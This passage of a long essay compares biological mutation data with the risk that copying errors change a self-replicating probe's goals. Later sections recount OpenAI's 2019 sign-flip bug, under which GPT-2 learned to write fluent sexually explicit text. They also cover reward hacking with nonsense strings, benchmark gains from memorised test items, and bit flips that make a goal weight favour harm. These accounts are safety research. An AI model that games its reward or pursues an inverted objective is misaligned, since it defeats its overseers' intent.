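That figure is too low because selection still operates inside a plaque, where healthier viruses multiply faster. When the same researchers engineered single mutations into two of the phages, the average loss was about twice as large, even with lethal mutations excluded. Mutation accumulation in viruses also misses lethal mutations, because a mutant that cannot reproduce never founds a new population. In flies, the method can reveal some of them, since a fly with one lethal copy of a gene can often survive on the healthy copy.

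Engineering mutations one at a time avoids both problems. Biologists pick a position in the genome at random, change the letter there, and try to grow the organism. If nothing grows, they must rule out a failed procedure. Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016), in *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, called a mutation lethal only after three failed attempts to grow the mutant. The unmutated virus had grown in all 19 attempts, so they expected far less than one misclassification among their 128 mutants.

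Deep mutational scanning tests thousands of variants of a gene at once. Biologists grow the variants together and use DNA sequencing to count each one before and after growth. If a variant's share falls from one in 10,000 to one in 40,000, it has reproduced poorly. A scan tries nearly every possible change, including some that seldom arise in nature. *Epimutations* therefore distinguishes scan results from the distribution of effects for new mutations, which depends on how often each change occurs.

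### Viruses

Sanjuán, Moya and Elena (2004) made the first such set of engineered single mutants for a whole virus. They changed single letters of vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, and compared each mutant's fitness with that of the unmutated virus. About 40% of the random changes were lethal and only about 4% were beneficial. Later experiments used the same approach on other viruses:

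| Virus | Lethal mutations | Average loss of fitness among survivors | Average loss including lethal mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vesicular stomatitis virus | 40% | 13% | 48% |
| Tobacco etch virus | 41% | 13% | 49% |
| Influenza A | 32% | 20% | 45% |
| Phage Qβ | 29% | 10% | 36% |
| Phage ΦX174 | 20% | 13% | 30% |

The phage figures come from only 42 and 45 mutants, and the difference between the two lethal shares could be due to chance. Still, the pattern is similar across these viruses: a single random change has roughly a 20% to 40% chance of being lethal, and most of the survivors are only somewhat worse at reproducing.

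This partly supports Ellery, who contrasted abject failure with enhanced performance. Failure is much more common than improvement, but more than half of the mutations in vesicular stomatitis virus caused neither. A mutant with a changed goal could be in that middle group.

Inserting or deleting material is more harmful than changing it. *Deep mutation, insertion and deletion scanning across the Enterovirus A proteome* tested changes across all the proteins of enterovirus A71, one cause of hand, foot and mouth disease. Most insertions and deletions were lethal. Of the deletions that removed a single amino acid (a protein building block), only one made the virus fitter. A copier that drops a bit could do similar damage to a probe's goal table by shifting every later entry by one bit, whereas the flipped bit that turns 5 into −3 changes only that entry.

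### Cells and animals

Cellular organisms usually tolerate mutations better than viruses do. Domingo-Calap and colleagues cite experiments on the gut bacterium *E. coli* in which more than 90% of strains missing a whole gene survived. Random DNA insertions reduced the bacterium's fitness by only 3% on average.

*Mutation bias alters the distribution of fitness effects of mutations* (Sane, Parveen and Agashe, 2025) measured the growth of 694 *E. coli* clones, each with one new mutation. The clones came from a normal strain and six strains that lacked DNA-repair genes. Across strains, the median effect on growth ranged from a 17.5% loss to a 2.5% gain in a rich broth, and from a 1.3% loss to a 6.3% gain in a poorer medium with glucose. These figures exclude lethal mutations, because a clone with one could not have grown.

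Each altered strain tends to make particular copying errors. The strains that made more of the errors already common in normal *E. coli* had up to ten times fewer beneficial mutations. Sane and colleagues explain that the common errors have already occurred during evolution and selection has kept the useful ones, while many useful rare errors have not yet occurred.

The kind of error also matters for a goal table. If a faulty copier only turns ones into zeros, it can change a 5 (0101) to 4 or 1 but never to −3. So g depends on which kinds of errors the copier makes as well as on the goal code.

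Biologists can't engineer thousands of random mutants of whales or wolves, so they infer the distribution of mutations' effects on fitness from DNA in natural populations. Harmful mutations seldom become common, and their scarcity indicates how harmful they are. *The distribution of fitness effects of nonsynonymous mutations varies phylogenetically across animals* (Lin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to mutations that change an amino acid in 11 species and subspecies. In mammals, 22% to 47% of these mutations reduce fitness by at least 1%, compared with no more than 5.4% in insects and birds. The method could not reliably estimate the proportion of lethal mutations.

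Lin and colleagues suggest that complexity may be part of the reason, because a random change in a complex organism can disrupt more traits. If so, complex organisms are not simply more robust, though the evidence is a correlation across a small number of animals.

### Why there are often two peaks

The distribution often has one peak near s = 0 and another at s = −1. In vesicular stomatitis virus, the average s is −0.48, mostly because 40% of mutations are lethal. The rest reduce fitness by 13% on average. The yeast used in baking and brewing shows a similar pattern. Of its mutations with effects large enough to detect in the laboratory, 30% to 40% are lethal.

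The distribution of mutational effects is likely to have two peaks whenever a genome contains parts of very different importance. A mutation that cuts short an essential protein is usually lethal, but one that slightly changes the same protein's surface may do almost nothing. In the influenza experiment, three of the four mutations that introduced a premature stop signal were lethal.

The peak near zero is probably higher than laboratory measurements suggest. Davies and colleagues treated lines of the worm *C. elegans* with a chemical that caused about 200 mutations in each line. From the worm's DNA, they estimated that at least 50 of these would be harmful in the wild. But the lines reproduced as if they had only 2.5 harmful mutations each. The other mutations either had tiny effects or did harm only in conditions harsher than a laboratory's. Testing how well a probe copies itself in a well-supplied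 shipyard might similarly miss faults that would matter at a distant star.

### Compact and spacious genomes

A high share of mutations is lethal in these viruses because their genomes are compact. In the phage experiments, 91% to 96% of the genome codes for proteins. Some genes overlap and some proteins do several jobs, so one changed letter can damage two functions. Visher and colleagues conclude that a virus's genome size matters more than whether the genome is DNA or RNA.

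Mammals have much more DNA than flies that natural selection doesn't seem to preserve. Estimates current in 2007 held that selection preserved only about 5% of a mammal's genome, so most random changes would make little or no difference. This is compatible with Lin and colleagues' result, which covers only changes to proteins. Those changes can be more harmful in mammals than in flies even if most mutations in a mammal's genome have little effect.

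A probe's full description might resemble either kind of genome, depending on how much spare code it contains and how tightly engineers compress it. The goal table in the earlier example is as dense as a virus's genome, since every bit of an entry affects its value. Unlike a virus's genes, an entry can usually take another value without stopping the probe from working, so an error in dense code is likely to have an effect but need not be lethal.

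### What makes genomes tolerant

A cell reads its genes in groups of three letters. The code is redundant because the 64 possible groups stand for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. GGA, GGC and GGG, for instance, all stand for the amino acid glycine, so an error that turns one into another leaves the protein unchanged. In the normal *E. coli* strain, 99 of 282 single-letter changes in genes were synonymous in this way.

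Synonymous mutations can be harmful because they can alter how a cell folds or reads its RNA. None killed the influenza virus, but one reduced its fitness to 0.17. Cuevas (2012) estimated that 5% of synonymous changes are lethal in single-stranded RNA viruses and that none are lethal in single-stranded DNA viruses. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over larger organisms. One group found many strongly harmful synonymous mutations in yeast, but critics questioned its methods. Experiments on human cells found that such mutations rarely matter.

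Plain binary numbers have no synonyms, since each of the 16 patterns in a four-bit entry means a different number. An error-correcting code adds synonyms. The Golay code has 2^23 patterns for 2^12 messages, or 2,048 patterns per message, compared with about three groups of letters per amino acid. A decoder can also restore the original pattern before copying it, whereas a cell usually passes on a synonymous mutation. An engineered description could therefore be much better protected than a genome in this respect.

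Protein stability provides another kind of tolerance. A protein has to fold into a particular shape to work, and many mutations make the fold slightly less stable. A protein that is more stable than it needs to be can take several such mutations before one makes it unfold. A planner that only compares scores can also tolerate small changes. If one planet scores 5 and the next best scores 3, changing the 5 to a 4 doesn't affect which planet the planner chooses, but changing it to −3 does.

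Many genomes also contain duplicate genes, so one copy can fail while the other keeps working. Li and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers gave *E. coli* either one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein and selected for a new colour. The bacteria with two copies accumulated more mutations but did not consistently reach the new colour faster, and one copy often stopped working before it could acquire a new use. A faulty copy can also interfere with a working one. In a protein made of four joined units, about 6% of harmful mutations also disrupted the product of the second copy.

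A probe could easily carry duplicate goal tables, but the benefit depends on how the planner uses them. If the planner reads only one table, the other has no effect. If it averages a correct value of 5 with a faulty −3, it gets 1 and still somewhat favours the planet. If it takes a majority vote among three tables, two of which are correct, it gets 5.

### Tolerance can help a mutant survive

Tolerance reduces g when it hides an error in the goal code, but it can raise g when it keeps a mutant alive. A probe that can refuel at almost any asteroid could survive a goal error that makes it avoid the best ones. A less adaptable probe with the same error might run out of fuel and leave no offspring.

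Neutral mutations can also make new forms available to later mutations. *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) models a population in which a fraction q of mutations are neutral. Each of the others produces one of K new forms, out of P possible forms. A neutral mutation changes which K forms the next mutation can produce. If K equals P, neutral mutations make no new forms available, and populations with a higher q always adapt more slowly. If K is much smaller than P, populations with a moderate q adapt fastest, because their members differ in which forms they can mutate into. In simulated RNA molecules of 40 letters, K was about 19 and P was more than 60,000.

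A line of probes could do the same if its errors were frequent enough. With u = 10^-3, about one probe in 1,500 would have two or more goal-code errors after 37 generations. Some of these would have a new aim that neither error could have produced alone. With u = 10^-9, a mission would almost certainly have no such probes.

### Fitness and changed aims

As in Avida, fitness measures only how well a mutant reproduces. A mutation that makes a bacterium swim towards something it used to avoid counts as neutral if the bacterium divides as fast as before. If the change slows its growth by 10%, it counts as harmful, like a mutation that weakens an enzyme. A single gene can redirect an animal's behaviour, but the distribution of fitness effects doesn't distinguish such mutants from others.

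It helps to split the viable share in two. Let v be the fraction of goal-code errors that leave a machine viable, and d the fraction of those viable machines that pursue something different and pass the difference on. Then

g = v × d

The virus experiments suggest a v of about 0.6 to 0.8 for random changes to a compact genome. A designed machine could have a much lower v, for the reasons Freitas and Merkle give. But if v is roughly as high as in viruses, it adds little to the uncertainty about g, since raising v from 0.6 to 1 would less than double g. The fitness measurements do not limit d in this way, and it could be one in ten or one in ten million.

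## Animals whose drives change with one gene

In some animals, a change in one gene alters what they seek but leaves them healthy and capable. At least some of these changes are inherited, so d is above zero in living things. These cases don't show how large d is, because researchers either searched for such genes or made the changes deliberately, and didn't count how many random mutations would have the same effect.

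### Courtship in fruit flies

A male fruit fly courts a female by following her, tapping her with a foreleg, singing with a vibrating wing, licking her and trying to copulate. Females do not normally court. The difference depends largely on how their cells process a gene called fruitless. A cell copies the gene into RNA, then splices the copy by cutting it up and joining some of the pieces. In males, the spliced RNA carries instructions for a protein called FruM, but in females it contains an early stop signal, so they make no working FruM. According to *The role of fruitless in specifying courtship behaviors across divergent Drosophila species*, only about 2,000 of a male's neurons, or 2%, contain the protein.

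Demir and Dickson (2005), in *fruitless splicing specifies male courtship behavior in Drosophila*, engineered flies that always spliced the *fruitless* gene in the male way or always in the female way. Males needed the male splicing to court normally. Otherwise normal females with the male splicing courted other females. They also courted males engineered to produce female pheromones (chemical signals), so they seem to have been responding to the same cue as a normal male.

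The *fruitless* gene has a fairly specific effect on behaviour. In *Male-specific fruitless specifies the neural substrates of Drosophila courtship behaviour*, Manoli, Foss and colleagues (2005) silenced the neurons that make FruM, the gene's male-specific protein, and the males stopped courting without any other gross change in behaviour. But females with FruM also fight males, according to *Brain Sex in Drosophila* (Oxford University Press), and other products of *fruitless* are necessary for general development.

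These changes are bad for reproduction. A female gains no offspring by courting another female. *The Sex-Determination Genes fruitless and doublesex Specify a Neural Substrate* reports that the altered females also court less than males do and never attempt copulation. In males, severe damage to the gene abolishes courtship, while some milder mutations lead males to court other males, according to *A Role for the Adult Fat Body in Drosophila Male Courtship Behavior*. FruM comes in at least three versions. In *Cellular and Behavioral Functions of fruitless Isoforms in Drosophila Courtship*, von Philipsborn, Jörchel and colleagues (2014) found that males without one of them fail to copulate.

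Demir and Dickson made their flies on purpose, but a random error could plausibly have a similar effect. Male splicing of fruitless RNA is the default, and female cells need two other proteins to splice it differently. An error that stopped those proteins from acting on fruitless could therefore give a female the male protein. Because females already carry the instructions for male courtship, the error could replace one drive with another instead of just removing one, as damage usually does.

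### Worms that feed together or alone

The worm *C. elegans* eats bacteria. On a laboratory dish, worms of the standard strain spread out and feed alone, while worms of a Hawaiian strain move quickly to where the food is thickest and gather in clumps, sometimes of hundreds. In 1998, Mario de Bono and Cornelia Bargmann traced the difference to a gene called npr-1, which encodes a receptor, a protein that lets a cell respond to a chemical signal. *Select Neuropeptides and their G-Protein Coupled Receptors* reports that the solitary worms have the amino acid valine at position 215 of the receptor, and the social worms have phenylalanine. Changing one letter of the gene can turn valine into phenylalanine (GTT into TTT, for example), so the smallest kind of copying error could produce this difference.

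*The FMRFamide-Like Peptide Family in Nematodes* explains that the phenylalanine version works less well, and that solitary worms also become social if they lose the gene's function altogether. The receptor therefore normally suppresses clumping. Wild worms tend to be more social than the standard strain, and *Variation in Social Feeding Behaviors and Interactions Among Caenorhabditis Nematodes* describes the solitary version as the mutation. That would make the standard strain, one of the most widely used laboratory animals in the world, the mutant.

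Both kinds of worm feed and reproduce, which makes npr-1 a better example than fruitless of a heritable change in behaviour. It is still an imperfect example, because the gene affects more than behaviour. Andersen, Bloom and colleagues (2014) found in *A Variant in the Neuropeptide Receptor npr-1 is a Major Determinant* that variation in the gene also affects how many offspring a worm has in its lifetime, its adult size and its susceptibility to a bacterial infection. The variation also accounts for differences in 247 measurements of gene activity.

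It is also unclear what the worms are seeking. *Regulation of hyperoxia-induced social behaviour in Pristionchus pacificus nematodes* calls the terms "social" and "solitary" oversimplified, because clumping may help worms avoid the stress of air with 21% oxygen. If so, the mutation may change how strongly a worm reacts to oxygen rather than how much it likes company. Armstrong's standard suggests testing whether worms that gather in ordinary air still gather when oxygen is low. If they do, company is a more plausible aim.

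### Rovers and sitters

Some fruit fly larvae, called rovers, travel further across a patch of food than others, called sitters, and move between patches more often. Marla Sokolowski and colleagues report in *Abstracts of the Fifth International Symposium on Molecular Insect Science* that the difference appears only when food is present, so sitters are not simply worse at crawling.

The gene responsible, called foraging, encodes an enzyme that regulates many other proteins and is less active in sitters. *Natural Variation in the Thermotolerance of Neural Function and Behavior* describes a sitter strain that researchers made by mutating rovers. The strain differs from rovers only in this gene. The gene also influences where females lay their eggs. In *'Foraging' for a place to lay eggs*, rovers laid a larger share of their eggs on poor food than sitters did, but sitters made the same choices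 as rovers when researchers raised the gene's activity to rover levels.

Neither form is clearly better at reproducing. According to *Trade-Off between Toxicity and Signal Detection Orchestrated by Frequency- and Density-Dependent Genes*, crowded conditions favour rovers and sparse ones favour sitters, which helps explain why both persist in nature.

The change in aim is modest, since rovers and sitters both look for food and differ in how readily they leave one patch for another. The closest equivalent in a probe's goal table would be an error that changed a score from 5 to 4 rather than to −3. Such an error may be the easiest for a probe to survive, but it is also the least alarming and the hardest for an inspector to notice.

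### Mothers that ignore their pups

In 1996, Jennifer Brown and colleagues reported on mice that lacked the fosB gene. The females seemed normal until they gave birth, according to the Roanoke Times. A mouse placed with her newborn pups usually crouches over them within a minute to keep them warm. The mutants investigated their pups but did not gather them up, and eventually retreated to a corner. The neglected pups died within a day or two.

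The mutants' poor care of pups doesn't seem to come from giving birth or from a poor sense of smell. *Cyclic AMP response element-binding protein is required for normal maternal nurturing behavior* reports that mutant females that have never been pregnant also retrieve pups poorly. *The Role of Olfactory Genes in the Expression of Rodent Paternal Care* adds that males without fosB can distinguish smells but are also less attentive to pups. In *Null mutation of the prolactin receptor gene produces a defect*, Lucas, Ormandy and colleagues (1998) found that mice with a damaged receptor for the hormone prolactin also cared poorly for pups but learned their way around a water maze normally.

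Mouse mothers with the fosB mutation have lost a drive without gaining another. They resemble the Avida organisms that stopped performing a task but kept copying themselves, except that the task the mice lost matters for reproduction, and most of their pups fail to thrive. The mutation could still spread through fathers whose mates are normal, but a line that depended on mutant mothers would soon shrink.

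Animals with changed drives often have fewer offspring because many drives evolved to help them reproduce. Some female flies with a damaged *retained* gene resist every courting male and are, in the Oxford textbook's words, "rendered sterile by their own behavior". A probe's goals would affect its reproduction in this way only if its planner also directed mining and copying.

### Voles without the oxytocin receptor

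Prairie voles are small rodents that, unlike most mammals, form lasting pairs. For decades, drug experiments indicated that these bonds depended on the hormone oxytocin. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* describes how females given oxytocin in the brain came to prefer a partner over a stranger, and how a drug that blocks oxytocin prevented this preference. Removing the oxytocin receptor should therefore have produced voles that did not bond.

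Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to make three separate lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. They housed each mutant with a normal vole of the opposite sex for a week, then tethered the partner and a stranger at opposite ends of an enclosure and let the mutant move freely between them for three hours. Mutants of both sexes in all three lines huddled more with their partners than with the strangers, much as normal voles do.

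Berendzen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the conflict with the earlier work. The drugs may also have acted on other receptors. Voles that grow up without the receptor may develop another way to bond, whereas a drug suddenly blocks the receptor in an adult brain that relies on it. Oxytocin can also act through a receptor for vasopressin, a related hormone, so the two receptors may have overlapping functions. The researchers found no compensating increase in either hormone, but they could not rule out subtler changes.

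The receptor still mattered for raising young. Mutant mothers cared for and nursed their pups, but fewer pups survived, and the survivors weighed less at weaning. Mouse mothers without the same receptor cannot release milk, and all their pups die. The effect of an error therefore depends on the rest of the animal, so a result from one rodent species may not apply to another.

A more sensitive test did find a change in bonding. Normal females prefer their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that mutants had no such preference at those times, but females developed one within a day and males within seven days. Even after bonding, mutant females were friendlier than normal females to unfamiliar males. Pair bonding thus has at least two parts,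 preferring a partner and rejecting strangers, and losing the receptor mainly weakens the second part in females. This looks more like losing a restraint than gaining a new aim. *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships* (The Transmitter) reports that the mutants are also slower to form friendships with voles of their own sex, and that these friendships are less stable.

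The vole results are a reason for caution about single-gene explanations, because a gene can influence a drive without being necessary for it. Other parts of the brain may do the same job, and this redundancy lowers d. Whether an error counts as neutral can also depend on when someone measures its effect. The loss of the receptor would have looked neutral for partner preference in a test after the voles had spent a week together, but not in a test of females after six hours.

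### How often losing a gene kills a mouse

The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, a group of 21 institutes, is disabling the protein-coding genes of the mouse one at a time. This gives a less selective picture than famous examples do. Its researchers mate two mice that each carry one disabled copy of a gene, so a quarter of the offspring should have no working copy. *The International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium (IMPC)* classifies a gene as lethal if no such offspring survive, and as subviable if they make up less than 12.5% of the pups.

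Cacheiro, Muñoz-Fuentes and colleagues (2020), in *Human and mouse essentiality screens as a resource for disease gene discovery*, report the results for 4,446 genes:

| Result of disabling the gene | Genes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal | 1,177 | 26.5% |
| Subviable | 437 | 9.8% |
| Viable, with at least one abnormality | 1,885 | 42.4% |
| Viable, with no abnormality found | 320 | 7.2% |
| Viable, but with too few tests to judge | 627 | 14.1% |

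So losing a gene is lethal or nearly so in about 36% of cases. The share that is viable with altered behaviour is harder to determine, because Cacheiro and colleagues do not count behavioural changes separately. The 42% with an abnormality is an upper limit on the cases found so far, since it includes a difference in any one of an average of 163 measurements per mouse, including body chemistry and anatomy.

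Even a behavioural abnormality need not be a changed drive. Wilson, Bülbül Ataç and colleagues (2025), in *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal*, explain that a mouse line can be classed as hyperactive based on how fast or how far the mice move in an open box. These measurements reveal little about what a mouse is trying to reach. The test would also miss a fosB mother's indifference to her pups. The consortium would still class her as viable, because it defines viability by whether mice survive, not whether they raise offspring.

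Disabling a gene is a much larger change than a typical copying error, which might alter one amino acid or nothing. These mice also lack both working copies of the gene, whereas a new mutation normally damages only one. The screen therefore overstates how often a random error would be lethal, and probably how often it would alter behaviour, and understates how often it would be neutral. The lethal share is similar to the 20% to 40% found for single-letter changes in viruses, but the mouse figure is for the loss of an entire gene.

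Data in *Investigating the effects of a cryptic splice site* (Nair, Steel and Lewis, 2024) support the same conclusion. Some of the consortium's mice have a large piece of DNA inserted to disrupt a gene, and others also lack an important section of the gene. Of the lines analysed, 29% of the first kind had a lethal abnormality and 17% had no detected abnormality, compared with 39% and 11% of the second kind. More thorough damage seems to kill more often, though the comparison is rough because the two groups cover different sets of genes.

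For changes of aim, however, the bias could go in either direction. Disabling a gene can show what happens without its protein, but not what happens when the protein appears in the wrong place or does something new. Removing npr-1 makes solitary worms gather, as the one-letter change does, but removing fruitless would never have shown that females can court, because they do so only when they make a protein they normally lack.

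### Why one gene can redirect an animal

Fruitless has so much influence because it controls a large system. FruM changes the presence, shape or connections of more than 60 types of brain neuron, according to a 2021 study by Brovkina and colleagues summarised by the Interactive Fly. Males and females share most of their genes but need different behaviour, so a switch between two complete sets of behaviour is useful to the species, and selection has had a long time to make both sets work. An error in the switch can therefore produce competent behaviour in the wrong sex, much as one or two errors reversed the tasks of Avida organisms from regularly changing environments.

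An engineered goal may have no such switch. If a probe carries instructions for only one purpose, an error cannot turn on a second one, so any new purpose would have to arise from the damaged code itself. That makes value mutants less likely than the fruit fly example suggests. A probe with a planner and a goal table is an exception, because one changed score can redirect it without a second set of instructions.

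## A reward function with its sign flipped

Flipping a sign reverses the imaginary probe's goal because its planner keeps working as before. In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI similarly reversed the goal of a language model in training, and the model learned to write fluent text of a kind OpenAI had told people to reject.

### How the training went wrong

The story comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue passages from books in a "positive and happy" way. No formula measures happiness, so paid labelers read four continuations at a time and picked the best. The researchers used these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to give any continuation a score, r. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust GPT-2 repeatedly, making it more likely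 to produce high-scoring text. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports that labelers preferred the model trained with 5,000 such choices to the original 88% of the time.

Maximising r alone doesn't produce good text. In a trial that replaced the labelers with a program for rating reviews, the model learned to write strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the program rated as 99.97% positive. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from natural language:

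R = r − β log(π/ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a continuation, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made a continuation a thousand times more likely, the logarithm is about 6.9, so the penalty is about 6.9β.

During one run, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. The labelers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if it was cheerful. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing innocent passages. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They found the bug remarkable because the result was "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

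"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" suggests letting any labeler stop the training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers halt a production line. This implies that labelers were still rating the model's text during the run. If so, their accurate ratings made the problem worse, because each time they rejected explicit text, the reversed reward favored it more.

### Why the text stayed fluent

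Ziegler and colleagues explain that a reversed reward would usually give incoherent text, but that the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. This is puzzling at first, since reversing a penalty on unnatural text ought to produce unnatural text. The likeliest explanation is that one flip reversed the whole of R, penalty included, and the other reversed the penalty a second time:

−R = −r + β log(π/ρ)

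becomes

−r − β log(π/ρ)

The second flip put the penalty back as it was, so only r remained reversed.

Under the normal objective, the best possible model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), which is the original model's probability ρ multiplied by a factor that grows with the score r. With r reversed and the penalty intact, the probability is proportional to ρ × e^(−r/β). This makes low-scoring text more likely, but the probability still depends on ρ, so strings that the original model would almost never write remain almost impossible.

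If the penalty is reversed too, it becomes a bonus for text that was unlikely under the original model. The best strategy is then to always write the single continuation that maximizes −r − β log ρ. For a random string of words, ρ is so small that −β log ρ exceeds any ordinary score.

Suppose that only four continuations were possible and that β is 0.5:

| Continuation | ρ | r | Probability under the normal objective | Probability with only r reversed | −r − β log ρ |
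|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.3 | 2 | 96% | 0.1% | −1.4 |
| Bland | 0.69 | 0 | 4% | 15% | 0.2 |
| Explicit | 0.01 | −3 | Almost 0 | 85% | 5.3 |
| Gibberish | 10^-100 | 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 115 |

With only r reversed, the model writes explicit text 85% of the time. When both terms are reversed, it always writes gibberish, which scores 115, compared with 5.3 for explicit text.

The model stayed competent because the penalty that protected its competence still worked. The formula has two signs, so there are three possible sign errors. Reversing the penalty, with or without r, produces gibberish, while reversing r alone produces fluent text of the worst-rated kind.

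The model meets Armstrong's informal standard for having a goal, since it reached the same outcome from very different starting passages. It is also a clear example of an error that changed what a system did without damaging its skill. But it was not a value mutant, because it could not copy itself and only continued a passage by a couple of dozen words or pieces of words.

### Errors before and after training

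We can't infer from this incident how often random errors have this effect, because a programmer made the mistake while reorganising code. Programmers' mistakes usually leave a program that runs, but a random edit to the same code might well have crashed it.

The timing of the error also matters. The language model learned after the sign had changed, so training adjusted the whole network to suit the reversed reward. Ziegler and colleagues' training runs normally used two million practice continuations. If the sign had flipped after training ended, the error would have been neutral. The model would have gone on writing cheerful text, because a finished model doesn't use its reward.

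Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, distinguishes the reward function used in training from any function that the trained system has learned to optimise internally. An error in the reward function can redirect a system only while it is still learning. An error could redirect a finished network only by altering its weights, and no further training would then adapt the rest of the network to the change.

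If a probe trains its offspring from scratch using inherited reward code, a flipped sign in that code could produce a competent mutant, much as it did at OpenAI. If the probe copies finished weights instead, an error in leftover reward code has no effect. A probe with a planner and a goal table needs no training, but if an error changes the scores in the table, the planner looks for actions that suit the new scores, so the result is similar to retraining.

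### Random rewards

An error in reward code might also scramble the reward instead of reversing it. In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems with randomly assigned rewards. According to the summary in *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse.

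Shao and colleagues suspected that the gains came from clipping, a limit on how far each training step can change the model, which may favour answers the model was already likely to give. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gains to test problems that Qwen had memorised. *Checking the Checkers* cites a test in which Qwen, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also found signs of memorisation in a newer Qwen model, but none in the Llama and OLMo models it tested.

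But memorisation can't be the whole explanation. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used newly generated arithmetic problems and versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its initial training. The earliest versions barely improved even with correct rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards but not much with random ones. Random rewards sometimes produced large gains in versions from the last stage.

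In one test, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens (words and pieces of words) but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The model answered 20.5% of test questions correctly at the start and 68.5% at the end of the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. The best runs are unusual, though. In another test with random rewards, a version of the model that began at 13.5% gained 13.7 points on average.

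Mao and colleagues think that random rewards occasionally reinforce useful behaviour that the model is already close to producing. If they are right, scrambling the reward brings out existing abilities rather than creating a new aim. The experiments are only weak evidence about aims, because they measured accuracy and might have missed other changes in behaviour.

Reversed rewards are still likely to be more dangerous than random ones, because they contain as much information as the original about which answers are right. A random reward contains none, so it can't consistently steer a learner anywhere. Flipping a sign bit is one of the few errors that would reverse a reward so neatly.

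### A goal stored as a 32-bit number

Suppose that a probe ranks its plans by

U = discoveries − w × harm

where w is 1.0. A plan that makes one discovery is then better than doing nothing only if it causes less than one unit of harm.

Computers commonly store such a weight in 32 bits. One bit gives the sign, eight give an exponent e, and 23 give a fraction f between 0 and 1. The value is

± 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f)

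For 1.0, the sign bit is 0, the exponent is 127 (01111111 in binary), and all the fraction bits are 0. There are 32 possible single-bit flips:

| Bits | New value of w | Effect on the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Sign (1 bit) | −1 | Seeks harm as well as discoveries |
| Lower exponent bits (7 bits) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.06, 0.004, 0.00002, 2 × 10^-10 or 5 × 10^-20 | Tolerates more harm |
| Top exponent bit (1 bit) | Infinity | Cannot rank its plans |
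| Fraction (23 bits) | Between 1.0000001 and 1.5 | Becomes slightly more cautious |

Only the sign flip creates a new aim. The probe still pursues discoveries, but it now gets as much reward for a unit of harm as for a discovery, so it will actively try to cause harm.

The seven flips that shrink w make the probe accept more harm for each discovery. When w is 0.5, it accepts up to two units of harm, and at 0.004 it accepts up to 256. At the smallest value, it accepts about 2 × 10^19 units, so it effectively ignores harm. These probes could be as destructive as the one that seeks harm, but they don't cause harm for its own sake.

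An infinite w probably breaks the probe. Any plan that causes harm scores minus infinity. Scoring a harmless plan requires multiplying infinity by zero, which computers record as "not a number", a value that never counts as higher than any other. A planner that looks for the highest score would therefore never find one.

The 23 fraction flips are mostly neutral, because 17 of them raise w by less than 1%. The largest raises it to 1.5, so the probe might reject a few plans that its parent would accept.

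About 3% of random flips within this 32-bit weight hit its sign bit, but g covers the whole goal code. If a million-bit goal code contains 1,000 weights like this one, one flip in 1,000 hits a sign bit. Even if every such flip produced a value mutant, these signs would contribute only 10^-3 to g, and a mission with 100 faulty copies would produce 0.1 mutants of this kind on average.

The effects also depend on the units. If engineers measured harm in units twice as large, they would need w = 2.0 to express the same goal. The exponent of 2.0 is stored as 128, or 10000000 in binary. Seven of its eight possible bit flips raise w, to between 4 and about 4 × 10^19, and so strengthen the restraint, whereas seven weakened it under the original units. The eighth flip now makes w exactly zero, which removes the restraint completely.

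Engineers could also store w without a sign bit, but the program would still have to subtract the harm term. On x86 processors, the instructions that add and subtract 32-bit numbers of this kind differ by one bit. A single flip in the program, instead of in the data, would then cause the reversal, like the flip that turns `argmax` into `argmin`.

### Keeping the opposite goal out of reach

Reversing the sign of w is dangerous partly because the goal code contains a measure of harm, which the mutant would then seek to increase. Yudkowsky's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* proposes designing advanced AI so that no small error leads to a fate worse than death.

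He first considers adding a decoy to the machine's goal. The machine would maximise U = V + W, where V is a complete statement of human values and W assigns its lowest value to a harmless event, such as writing a particular code on a piece of paper. If an error flipped the sign of U, the machine would fill the universe with these pieces of paper. This would be a catastrophe, but less bad than the worst outcome by human standards.

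Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail because an intelligent machine would notice that the event is a danger only because W is part of its goals, and could remove the danger by leaving W out of its successor's goals. He suggests choosing an event that happens occasionally anyway, and giving it a small weight so that the machine doesn't spend all its effort on preventing it. Even then, the decoy works only if the error reverses the whole of U. If the error reversed only V, or one weight inside it, the machine would still avoid the pieces of paper while pursuing something terrible.

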